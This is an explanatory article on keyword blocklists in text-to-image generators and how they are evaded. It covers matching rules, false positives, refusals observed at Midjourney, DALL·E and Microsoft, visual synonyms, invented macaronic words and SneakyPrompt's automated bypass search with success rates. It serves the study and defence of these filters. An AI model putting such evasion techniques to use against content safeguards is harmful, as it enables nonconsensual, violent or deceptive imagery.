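# Keyword blocklists in text-to-image generators: how they work, how they are evaded, and what replaced them

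## How a banned-word filter works in an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture within seconds. The prompt might be "a lighthouse in a storm". Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 brought such programs to a wide public in 2022, and their operators soon faced requests they did not want to fulfil, such as those for sexual images, gore and pictures of real politicians. The simplest solution was a keyword blocklist, a list of words and phrases that trigger a refusal when they appear in a prompt. Both services relied on one in 2022 and 2023. How well a blocklist can work depends on where it sits in the generator and how the later parts process the same text.

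### The path of a prompt

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a general scheme for text-to-image systems in which a prompt such as "a robin on a branch" passes through a chain of components, and the operator can place a filter at several points in the chain.

The blocklist check runs first and needs only the prompt's string of characters. If it finds a listed term, the user gets an error message and the generator makes no image. OpenAI says on its product page, *DALL·E 2*, that it won't generate an image when its filters flag a text prompt or an uploaded picture.

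Some systems then rewrite the prompt. In DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, a language model expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Villa and colleagues recorded it turning a request for a fluffy cat into a paragraph describing a bushy tail, a sunny window ledge, house plants and a light blue curtain. The operator of such a system has both the original and the expanded prompt to check, and a blocklist may well block one but not the other.

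Next, the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Robin" may be one token, while a rare or misspelt word becomes several. The encoder can split any string of letters, including strings that are in no dictionary. It then produces an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers. Training arranges these numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "A robin on a branch" lies near "a small bird on a twig", although only the second contains the word "bird". Many generators use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions and gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings.

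The image model draws the picture, and in most of the well-known generators of 2022 it was a diffusion model. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) explains that diffusion models start from random noise and remove it little by little, guided by the embedding of the prompt. The image model receives only the numbers in this embedding, not the letters of the prompt.

Finally, a service can check the finished image before delivering it. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, checks both prompts and images on its own services, and either blurs what its filter flags or blocks the generation.

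### The matching rule

The filter refuses a prompt if any term on the blocklist occurs in it. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining what counts as an occurrence, which is up to the operator.

A blocklist can match substrings or whole words. A substring rule looks for the listed letters anywhere in the prompt, so listing "cat" also blocks "a cathedral at dawn". *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2024) included a substring blocklist in its comparison of several filters, flagging a prompt if any substring matched an entry on lists from Midjourney and Leonardo.AI, another image service. A whole-word rule allows the cathedral prompt, but it also allows "two cats" unless the plural is listed separately. A whole-word rule also has to define where words end. If they end only at spaces, "cat," with a comma attached doesn't match "cat".

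Most filters can handle capital letters by converting all text to lower case before comparing it with the list, but they then can't distinguish a robin from a man named Robin. Spelling variants are harder, since the operator must either list each form or write a pattern that covers several, and a pattern covers only the variants its writer thought of. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes both options for developers, who can enter each term as an exact match or as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. For instance, the expression `\bcats?\b` matches "cat" and "cats" as whole words but does not match "cathedral".

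An operator who lists "cat on a sofa" instead of "cat" will block fewer harmless prompts, but the filter will no longer catch "a cat asleep on a sofa". The ready-made profanity list that Microsoft supplies for its content filters is in English, so a developer with users who write in other languages has to add terms by hand. These added terms can block harmless words in English. For example, the French for "cat" is "chat", and a list with that entry refuses an English request for two friends having a chat.

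### Why operators began with lists

Checking a prompt against a list of banned words takes very little computing time. To find out how DALL·E 2 filtered prompts, Villa and colleagues collected 25 words that the service refused, sent each one repeatedly and timed the replies. Every refusal arrived within 0.25 seconds, including network delay. Slightly misspelt versions of the same words took longer to refuse, which suggests that an exact-match list missed them and a slower second filter caught them. DALL·E 3 could take 15 seconds or more to produce a picture. Although this compares two versions of the product, the gap is so wide that the difference in version hardly matters.

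Because the blocklist runs before the image model, each refusal also saves the computing needed to generate an image. These savings have grown since 2022. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports an output of 4 billion images a week and a generation time of about six seconds for a low-quality image on the fastest setting. At that volume, a check that stops one request in a hundred saves the operator from generating about 40 million images a week.

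Lists are also predictable. The same prompt always gets the same result, and the operator can point to the entry that blocked it. Not every filter is this consistent. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted the identical prompt on another try, which they attributed to the randomness of the language model that rewrites prompts.

Finally, anyone can amend a list. In Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation service that Microsoft sells to developers, a new term usually takes effect within five minutes, and the service reports which term matched and where in the text. The lists can hold up to 10,000 terms in total. An operator who discovers an unwanted kind of picture can respond much faster by adding a term than by correcting a trained model, which generally means collecting examples and training it again.

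### A filter with one word

Suppose an operator tries to prevent pictures of birds by banning only the word "bird". The filter correctly blocks "a bird on a branch", but it also blocks "a bird's-eye view of a city", which contains no bird. Blocking a harmless request like this is called a false positive. The filter allows "a robin on a branch", so the user gets a picture of a bird. Failing to block a request that breaks the rules is called a miss.

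The table adds a few more prompts and two other versions of the filter. All three versions ignore capitalization, and the whole-word versions treat an apostrophe as the end of a word.

| Prompt | Asks for a bird? | "bird" as a whole word | "bird" as a substring | "bird", "birds", "robin", "crane" as whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird on a branch | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Two birds on a wire | yes | pass (miss) | refuse | refuse |
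| A robin on a branch | yes | pass (miss) | pass (miss) | refuse |
| A crane standing in a marsh | yes | pass (miss) | pass (miss) | refuse |
| A small feathered animal singing in a tree | yes | pass (miss) | pass (miss) | pass (miss) |
| A bird's-eye view of a city | no | refuse (false positive) | refuse (false positive) | refuse (false positive) |
| A ladybird on a leaf | no | pass | refuse (false positive) | pass |
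| A crane on a building site | no | pass | pass | refuse (false positive) |
| A portrait of Robin Hood | no | pass | pass | refuse (false positive) |

Recall, the share of rule-breaking prompts that a filter catches, rises from one in five with the single whole word to two in five with the substring rule and four in five with the longer list. False positives also rise, from one in four harmless prompts to two in four and then three in four. The prompts are hand-picked, so these rates don't predict performance on real traffic. But under a fixed matching rule, a longer list refuses everything the shorter list refused, and possibly more, so adding a word can never increase the misses or reduce the false positives. Adding "woodpecker" would block few harmless prompts because the word has few other uses, while adding "crane" would block more. The operator can reduce false positives by writing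 exceptions for phrases such as "bird's-eye view", but has to think of and maintain each one.

The image service Fotor warns users in *Why is the image "not approved"?* that it may ban seemingly harmless words if slang has given them an offensive meaning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested a long blocklist on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their collection of 6,432 risky prompts. Without a filter, the model produced a prohibited image for an average of 79 per cent of prompts across 14 categories of risk. With the list, the average fell to 11.9 per cent. For drug crimes the share fell from 74.1 to 1.0 per cent, but for a mixed category of disturbing content it fell only from 78.9 to 29.4 per cent, perhaps because such scenes have no distinctive vocabulary. These are good results for such a crude device, but the test favoured it. Zhang and colleagues found existing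 lists too narrow, so they wrote a new one for the categories in their own collection, and they had edited the prompts to state their meaning clearly. Because every prompt was risky, the test also did not measure how often the list blocks harmless prompts, and a filter that refused everything would have scored 0 per cent.

False positives should be counted separately, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a blocklist is meant to stop pictures of birds, and 1,000 of a million prompts ask for one. If the list catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest, it blocks 800 bird prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for wrongful refusals, consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Language models wrote the candidates, another model removed any that were harmful, and the benchmark kept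 those that a test model refused often enough in eight attempts. A filter's score on these prompts measures how it handles hard cases, and overstates how often ordinary users are wrongly refused.

### Letters and associations

The feathered animal prompt in the table passes every version of the list, and adding more entries of the same kind would not reliably block similar prompts. A blocklist only compares letters, while the generator responds to associations it learned from captioned pictures, and far more strings can trigger those associations than anyone could list. The text encoder can therefore associate a prompt with birds even when the prompt contains no listed word.

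OpenAI encountered this problem while testing DALL·E 3, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) uses the term "visual synonym" for an innocent description of something that looks like the banned thing. A human reader would understand most visual synonyms. Other strings, such as words that researchers have invented by combining pieces of real ones, mean nothing to a person but still affect the image. The encoder splits these strings into tokens like any other text, and the resulting embedding may be close to that of a banned word.

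The same mismatch causes false positives. The prompt "a bird's-eye view of a city" contains the listed word "bird", but the generator would draw rooftops and streets.

### Three other kinds of filter

If letters are the wrong thing to compare, an operator can compare embeddings instead. An embedding-similarity filter stores the embeddings of some forbidden concepts and measures how close a new prompt or picture comes to each. The usual measure for two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity,

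$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A bird filter of this type would store the embedding of "bird" and refuse anything above a chosen threshold, so it could catch the robin without an entry for robins.

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter applies the method to the finished picture. Its makers did not document it, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed it from the public code. The filter computes the picture's CLIP embedding, compares it with 17 fixed concepts, and discards the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. If the picture is close to one of a further set of "special care" concepts, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. The choice of thresholds still involves a trade-off between misses and false positives. Boykis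 (2022), for example, got a black box in place of a dolphin when trying out Stable Diffusion for a blog post.

A prompt classifier is a model trained to predict from the whole prompt whether a request breaks the rules. It learns from examples labelled by people or other models, so it can in principle classify "crane" differently in a prompt about a marsh than in one about a building site. Many classifiers use their own text encoder, which may represent the same words differently from the generator's. *InGuard* (2026) avoids this mismatch, and a second round of encoding, by using the token embeddings that the generator's text encoder has already produced to guide the image. It averages these embeddings and passes the result to a small neural network, which grades the prompt separately for pornography, gore, and protected characters or brands.

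An image classifier is a trained model that judges the generated picture, regardless of how the prompt was worded. OpenAI built one for DALL·E 3 by attaching a small scoring model to CLIP's image encoder. The drawback is that the classifier can only run after the operator has used the computing power to generate the picture. Villa and colleagues noticed a small cluster of DALL·E 3 refusals at about 12.5 seconds, just after most successful images arrived, and interpreted it as a sign of such a check.

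Operators can combine all of these. In October 2023, OpenAI listed blocklists among the safeguards of DALL·E 3, along with prompt classifiers, rewriting and image classifiers. By September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described a different set of safeguards. Language models check the request against policy, and a model trained to reason about intent and policy examines the inputs and the finished image. The card mentions no blocklist, though OpenAI may still keep one. Microsoft now tells developers that its classifiers are sufficient for most moderation and presents lists as a way to add terms specific to their own use. Developers can still save computation by having the analysis stop at the first match on the list, before the classifiers run.

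## What was observed in Midjourney, DALL·E and Microsoft's image tools

Outsiders learned about the blocklists of Midjourney, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly by typing prompts and noting which ones the services refused. A refusal shows that a service rejected a particular prompt on a particular date, but not what else is on the list or how the operator's code works. Often it isn't certain that a list was responsible, since a trained classifier could reject the same prompt with the same message. Reports of evasion are a poor guide to how often it succeeds, because people tend to publish only the wordings that worked.

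Midjourney's refusals in early 2023 are the most informative because they named the blocked word. For The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), a reporter asked Midjourney and DALL·E 2 for images of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. DALL·E 2 returned "It looks like this request may not follow our content policy." Midjourney returned "The word 'abortion' is banned", followed by a warning that users who got around the filter to break the rules could lose access.

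### Midjourney's banned words

In February 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Midjourney was refusing medical terms for the reproductive system. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, had tried to make a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. When Midjourney refused, she tried related words and sent the results to the magazine. The refused terms included "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm" and "cervix", while Midjourney accepted "liver" and "kidney". The Intercept's reporter later found that Midjourney also banned "condom" and "IUD", and that it would draw a stethoscope but not a speculum, the instrument doctors use to examine the cervix.

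David Holz, Midjourney's founder, described these bans as a stopgap to prevent violent and sexual pictures while the company "improves things on the AI side", according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn*. Moderators watched how people used particular words and what pictures came out, and changed the bans from time to time. They added words that kept turning up with bad pictures, which would explain why the list looked arbitrary from outside, banning "placenta" but not "kidney".

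The bans did not work very well even on the subject they targeted. Rockwell got past one by using the British spelling of a medical term, and Midjourney returned pictures with nudity and injuries unrelated to medicine. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts was the cheapest and quickest remedy available to companies, and that it produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Howe gave no counts, but Rockwell had encountered both kinds of error.

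Midjourney also banned the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, while letting users make pictures of Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and other leaders. Holz had explained the ban on Discord in the summer of 2022, and the Washington Post brought it to wide attention the following March. According to Fox News's account of the messages, the company banned Xi's name only after users abused it. "We just want to minimize drama," Holz wrote, adding that political satire was "pretty not-okay" in China and could at some point endanger people there who used the service.

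For *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping*, the photography news site PetaPixel asked Midjourney for a photorealistic portrait of Biden surrounded by Disney characters and got one. When it sent the same prompt with Xi's name, Midjourney returned a message that the phrase "President Xi" was banned. Because only the name had changed, this is strong evidence for a single test that the name triggered the refusal. PetaPixel also saw users get around the ban by rearranging their prompts, which is consistent with a list that contained certain phrases but not every way of referring to Xi.

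Some bans followed particular incidents. In March 2023, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of police officers taking away a handcuffed Donald Trump, and he said he was banned afterwards, according to Fortune (2023). Midjourney then restricted some depictions of arrests, according to Techdirt's summary of the Washington Post report, which also lists "Afghanistan" as a restricted term. An arrest is an ordinary subject for a crime novel's cover, so the block probably stopped some harmless requests as well, though there is no public count of them.

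Holz would not publish the list. PetaPixel's article on the medical terms says that Midjourney's guidelines page listed the banned keywords, but the passages The Intercept quotes from the guidelines name only types of content, such as nudity and sexual organs. A published list would have gone out of date quickly anyway. Midjourney accepted many variations of one prompt from Boucher (2023), a user who wrote about his experiments, on 5 April 2023, but refused the prompt on 8 July. By then it was also refusing a prompt for Joe Biden in a hospital gown, with a warning that Boucher found "very unclear and imprecise". Holz had told The Intercept in April that he was testing algorithms that "won't rely on 'banned words'", so later refusals may not have come from the list, even if they looked like the earlier ones.

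### Refusals that named no word

Early users of DALL·E 2 had to guess why their prompts were refused. In *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, one of them, elenech, recalls getting a content policy error after asking for a picture in the style of Camille Pissarro. Suspecting that the first four letters of the painter's name were to blame, elenech tried the painter Dicksee and then Moby Dick in a pink ocean, and got the same error both times. A prompt for "a big blue whale" in the same ocean was accepted.

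A substring rule would explain all three refusals, while a whole-word rule would explain only Moby Dick. The substring explanation is plausible, but elenech could not confirm it because the error message did not identify a term. The filter was also changing. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), published in May, about a month after the first previews, announced that the company had already improved its text filters. Pissarro may have become acceptable soon afterwards.

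Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used DALL·E 3, also had unexplained refusals in September 2023. It refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" every time, even for a picture of Caesar petting a cat, but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own. A blocklist containing the two full names as phrases would produce this pattern, but it is much less clear why anyone would have added them. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* suggests an association with a famous painting of Caesar's assassination, or an automatic reaction to a flood of requests, since jokes about how often men think of the Roman Empire were popular that month. Neither explanation is very convincing, because Aurelius was not assassinated and Bing accepted Caligula, Nero and Genghis Khan. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that people did not perceive as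 harmful.

### Visual synonyms

The blue whale was a harmless example of what OpenAI calls a visual synonym. The term goes back at least to OpenAI's April 2022 system card for DALL·E 2, which elenech quotes and which gives the example of ketchup for blood. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that users could describe forbidden content by its appearance and get similar pictures, even though the company had removed much explicit material from the training data. It wrote that preventing this effectively would require prompt classifiers that learn from the pictures a prompt leads to as well as from explicit language in the prompt.

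Eighteen months later, testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 found that they could still ask for "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI was noticeably less hopeful than it had been in 2022, and now regarded such visual synonyms as a weakness of the input classifiers themselves and a reason to have several layers of protection.

Visual synonyms are hard to block because the words themselves are harmless. An operator could add "ketchup" to the list, but would then refuse every request for a hot dog with ketchup. OpenAI defines visual synonyms partly by the user's intent, which separates them from harmless prompts that happen to produce a suggestive picture. A blocklist can't detect intent, so it can't distinguish a user who wants a man with ketchup all over his shirt to look like a murder victim from one who wants a messy eater.

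Blocklists of names also miss public figures whom the prompt does not name. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests to an early version of DALL·E 3 and found about 3,500 images containing public figures, some of whom the user had not named. It responded by lengthening its blocklist of public figures and adding a check on the finished images, which could catch a public figure even when the prompt contained no name.

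Midjourney's filter could also be evaded by substituting words. In 2023, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the name of a food that looks like blood to get a picture of a politician with bloody hands. The group produced dozens of racist and conspiratorial images in all, according to eMarketer's *Study: Midjourney is subject to manipulation for disinformation purposes*, although Midjourney had 68 content moderators in addition to its automatic blocks. The images show that the method worked, but calculating how often it worked would also require the number of failed attempts.

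There is also little evidence of how common the trick is among ordinary users. *ART* (2024) is a project that trains language models to find harmless-looking prompts with unsafe results. Only five of the 8,183 prompts in its training set used ketchup to stand for blood, but that count covers just one substitute for one forbidden thing.

### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft's image tools drew public criticism several times between late 2023 and early 2024, and each time the company changed which prompts the tools accepted. The first case involved a trademark, Disney's logo, which people had been putting on fake film posters made with Bing. OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records press reports of 17 November that Microsoft had begun to block certain terms in response. When a reporter for 404 Media tried "Disney" the following Monday, Bing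 rejected it. The reporter then described the studio by its reputation and the first and last letters of its name, and got a slightly blurry version of the logo. A few minutes later Bing accepted the word "Disney" again and drew the logo perfectly, so a single test that morning would have given a wrong idea of the policy.

In the second, much more serious case, sexual images of Taylor Swift made without her consent spread widely on Twitter in January 2024. 404 Media traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members used Microsoft Designer, another of the company's image generators. According to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*, users got around Microsoft's blocks by misspelling names and describing what they wanted without explicit terms.

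404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft then added protections and said that users who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access. Microsoft did not say what the protections were. It could have quickly added misspelled names to a blocklist, but a name can be misspelled in many ways, and blocking the descriptions would have required a different method.

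On 6 March 2024, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, sent letters to US regulators and the company's board, complaining that its image generator made offensive and harmful pictures too easily, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. Two days later, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) relayed CNBC's finding that the tool, by then part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, now refused the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the same terms and also got refusals. The Decoder noted that other problems remained, and that the tool still produced violent scenes of car crashes.

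None of these phrases is offensive, but CNBC had found the tool producing images of demons and monsters alongside terminology about abortion rights. Microsoft was refusing harmless requests because its image model handled them badly. Midjourney had done much the same with medical terms, though Holz admitted that the real fix would be to repair the model. A blocklist used this way hides a fault in the generator, and the users it harms are those with a legitimate interest in the subject.

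When Windows Central asked for a picture of a pro-choice person, Copilot answered that "some words" might be "automatically blocked at this time", which suggests a keyword blocklist. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024) reports that Copilot also refused the misspelling "pro choce". Microsoft may have listed the misspelling too, used a matching rule that tolerates small errors, or had a second filter behind the list, and the refusal looks the same in all three cases.

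### Timing the refusals of DALL·E 2

Villa and colleagues ran a timing test on DALL·E 2 that can help tell such possibilities apart without access to the operator's code. They chose 25 words, including the names of political leaders and terms from an earlier study of Stable Diffusion's filter, and paired each word with a version with at least one letter changed. They alternated between the two over repeated requests, so that a temporary change in the load on OpenAI's servers would affect both, and took the median response time for each.

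DALL·E 2 took longer to refuse the altered spellings, and its refusal times for them varied much more. If the two groups did not really differ, a difference in speed this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments (*t*(48) = −8.31). The most natural explanation is still a list backed by a second filter. DALL·E 2 could instead have stored the prompts it had just refused and rejected repeats immediately, but that would also have sped up the repeated misspellings, which stayed slow.

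Villa and colleagues suspect that the second filter compared the prompt's CLIP embedding with those of forbidden concepts, though they could not verify this from outside. Computing an embedding takes more work than looking up a word, so server load would affect it more, which fits the greater variation.

DALL·E 2 still refused all the altered spellings, so they don't count as successful evasions. This result helps correct the impression left by stories about Designer, where people heard only about the misspellings that worked. But the second filter could be evaded by other means. Villa and colleagues cite a 57 per cent success rate against DALL·E 2 for SneakyPrompt, an automated search for alternative wordings. Their own 25 words can't be used to estimate the length of the list or the share of rule-breaking prompts it caught, because they picked words they already knew DALL·E 2 would refuse.

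Villa and colleagues also checked whether DALL·E 3 had inherited DALL·E 2's filter. They sent 84 risky prompts to both systems and got the same result on 65. DALL·E 2 alone refused 8, and DALL·E 3 alone refused 11. These differences are not conclusive, because DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts and might have applied the old filter to the new text. The researchers therefore took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3's responses and gave them directly to DALL·E 2, which refused 23 that DALL·E 3 had accepted. The filters were evidently different, so a list of words compiled from one product's refusals would have been an unreliable guide to the other, even though OpenAI made both. The same caution applies to OpenAI's newer systems, such as the one described in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

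### DALL·E 3 in 27 languages

In the study's largest test, Villa and colleagues prepared 42 risky prompts, mostly from earlier research, in 27 languages and with three different opening instructions, for a total of 3,402 prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 of them, just over half.

DALL·E 3 tended to accept more prompts in languages with little text on the web. Villa and colleagues measured the amount of text in each language by its number of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which has more than a billion pages in English but only tens of thousands in the rarest languages tested. The trend was loose, since acceptance varied widely among languages with little text and was not higher in all of them. The likely reason for the trend is that developers train language models to refuse harmful requests mainly in English, and this training carries over poorly to languages that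 are rare in the models' training data.

An accepted prompt did not always lead to the picture that the prompt described, because DALL·E 3's language model often toned down the text while rewriting it. Villa and colleagues examined 33 accepted English prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, a text classifier that gives a score for each of 11 kinds of harmful content. They treated the scores as a vector, **m**, and calculated the change in its length:

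$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{m}_{\text{revised}}\rVert-\lVert \mathbf{m}_{\text{original}}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{m}_{\text{original}}\rVert}\times 100\%.$$

The median change was −83.7 per cent, so at least in English, acceptance rates overstate how often users got what the original prompt described.

A system can accept a prompt and then make it harmless, so the images matter more than the acceptance rates. Villa and colleagues therefore ran an image classifier on the images as well. In one of the languages with little web text, DALL·E 3 produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as in English, so the gap in coverage did not come only from prompts that the system accepted and then made harmless. Villa and colleagues recommend that operators detect prompts in other languages and translate them into a well-covered one before checking them.

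## Experiments with invented words and automated search

Users' reports show that some wordings got past the filters of deployed services, but they seldom explain why the image model still produced the intended images. Researchers began studying this question in 2022, first with strings that looked like gibberish.

### DALL·E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

When users requested a picture containing writing, DALL·E 2 usually drew letters that made no words. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, suggested that this lettering was less random than it looked. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then typed the nonsense from the picture back in as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Another string seemed to mean bugs or pests. When they joined the bird string and the bug string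 with the word "eating", some images showed birds eating bugs.

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the text encoder gave the bird string an embedding close to that of "bird", and warned that gibberish might get a request past a text filter. They also reported that the bug string produced bugs in only about half of its images, and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird string sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different style, and finding any reliable string took a lot of experimentation. Anyone who tries enough strings will find a few that seem to mean something by chance, and Daras and Dimakis did not say how many they discarded.

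Others were soon sceptical. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, argued that words in a real language should keep their meaning in longer prompts. He added "3d render" to a prompt that was supposed to mean bugs and got sea-related pictures, The Independent reported. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* concluded that DALL·E 2 probably had no secret language and that it might have its own vocabulary, though even that was uncertain.

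Raphaël Millière of Columbia University raised a more specific objection in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022). Millière noted that most of DALL·E 2's gibberish had no consistent effect when used as a prompt, and that shared word pieces might explain the exceptions. The text encoder splits "Apoploe" into tokens, some of which also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names for the swift and weaver families. The string may therefore have produced birds at least partly because it was a garbled version of real bird names. Millière did not prove this explanation, but it assumes much less about the model than a private language does.

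### Macaronic words

If pieces of real words can suggest a picture, it should be possible to invent a word that suggests a chosen one. Millière did this by combining pieces of words from several languages, and called the results macaronic, after an old term for verse that mixes languages. For example, "uccoisegeljaros" joins "ucc" from the Italian "uccelli", "oise" from the French "oiseaux", "gel" from the German "Vögel" and "jaros" from the Spanish "pájaros", which all mean "birds". Few readers would guess what the invented word means, but DALL·E 2 generated pictures of birds from it.

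The pieces carry meaning because the encoder was trained on web captions, which included many languages even where nobody had set out to collect them. Suppose the encoder splits the Spanish word into "pa" and "jaros". "Pa" occurs in too many words to have a specific meaning, but "jaros" appears mainly in captions about birds, so the encoder learns to associate it with pictures of birds. An invented word made of four such pieces combines four associations with birds. Exact token boundaries mattered little, however. Millière cut "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" from the same four words without respecting those boundaries, and they worked just as well.

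A blocklist containing "bird" and all four foreign words would miss "uccoisegeljaros", even with a substring rule, because the invented word contains none of the listed words in full. The operator could add it to the list, but parts of the same four words can be combined into many others.

Millière's published examples were harmless, including butterflies, rabbits, cliffs and firefighters. He inferred from them that macaronic words could defeat blocklists, but did not measure a bypass rate. Invented words can get past a blocklist, since no list can contain every word that someone might invent. It is less certain that the generator would then draw something prohibited, particularly DALL·E 2, which was trained on filtered data.

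### Evocative words

Millière also tried what he called evocative words, which contain no meaningful piece of a real word but look as if they belong to a particular vocabulary. Made-up Latin in the style of species names produced pictures of organisms, and "Woldenbüchel", a made-up place name, produced what looked like a German or Austrian village.

An evocative word gives the user much less control than a macaronic one, since it suggests only a broad category. Adding pieces of English narrows the result ("flyosus wingensis" gave flying insects) but also makes the word easier for a person or a substring rule to recognise. Millière therefore considered evocative words the smaller threat to filters.

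### How reliable invented words are

Some of the words stopped working when Millière tried them in DALL·E mini, a separate, smaller model that splits text differently and does not use diffusion. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E mini, while "maripofarterling", made from the same languages, produced butterflies in both. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced houses in DALL·E mini. Millière suggested that the smaller model might have responded to the French look of the whole word and drawn French-looking buildings, which would mean the word failed as a macaronic prompt but worked as an evocative one. He also speculated that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn stronger associations across languages, but these two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle that.

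In a larger experiment for *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) compared 200 nonsense words built from suggestive English sounds, such as "cr-" (crash, crush) and "-oid" (android), with 100 random but pronounceable ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 pictures for each word. A word's score was the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 pictures in the experiment, came from the same word. The suggestive words averaged 0.37 and the random ones 0.21. This is a clear difference, but even for the suggestive words, most pictures had their closest match under a different word.

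Only seven of the 200 suggestive words scored a perfect 1. Fraser traced four of these to real words or names. "Skogum", for example, produced forests, and "skog" is Swedish for "forest". The other three were supposedly pure inventions: "snudgeoid" (robots), "crashax" (dune buggies) and "broomix" (cartoon characters). But Fraser had disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" for containing "crash" and "groom", and by that standard "crashax" and "broomix" should be disqualified too. The experiment is better evidence for Millière's explanation based on word pieces than for meaning in sounds alone. It also measured only whether a word's pictures resembled one another. Someone trying to evade a filter needs a particular picture, which is harder to get.

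In newer generators, an unfamiliar word may have no useful effect. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) tested Midjourney on 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including altered words, rare names, and Finnish and Tagalog words. Midjourney often produced one of a few default images. Even the real Tagalog words for "dog" and "fire" produced overlapping sets of these images. The researchers chose the prompts for their obscurity, so the result doesn't show how often an invented word would fail.

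One of the stock pictures showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat. A researcher looking for invented words that produce pictures of birds could easily have counted it as a success, which is a good reason to test unrelated nonsense alongside any promising string.

### SneakyPrompt

Making up words by hand is slow. In 2023, Yang and colleagues automated the search for substitutes with SneakyPrompt, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The program takes a blocked prompt, replaces the flagged word, and uses the service's responses to find a substitute that passes the filter and still produces an image close to what the original prompt described.

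To demonstrate this without offensive images, Yang and colleagues added a filter for cats and dogs to DALL·E 2. One of the prompts that got a cat past it was "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little glucose". In an example from the first version of the study, a "playful shksje" replaces a dog chasing a frisbee around a park. The other words in both sentences already suggest a pet, so almost any substitute might have worked as long as it wasn't "cat" or "dog". This is a weakness of blocklists, because removing a word from a prompt leaves the context that implies it.

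For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts for prohibited images and another 100 about cats and dogs. They attached several filters to Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and also tested DALL·E 2 with whatever filter OpenAI was using. The table gives the results for the prohibited prompts. A query is one request to the generator. The last column gives the bypass rate when the researchers reused successful prompts.

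| Filter | Learned parameters | Bypass rate | Mean queries | Bypass rate on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | none | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | none | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Text classifier | 67.0 million | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 2.3 million | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 0.2 million | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
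| DALL·E 2's own filter | unknown | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

These figures are the same in the first and published versions, but the definition of the bypass rate changed. The first version divided successful prompts by the total number of queries. The researchers can't have calculated it that way, because a search that averages 2.26 queries could not then score 100 per cent. The published version divides by the number of adversarial prompts, which fits the table.

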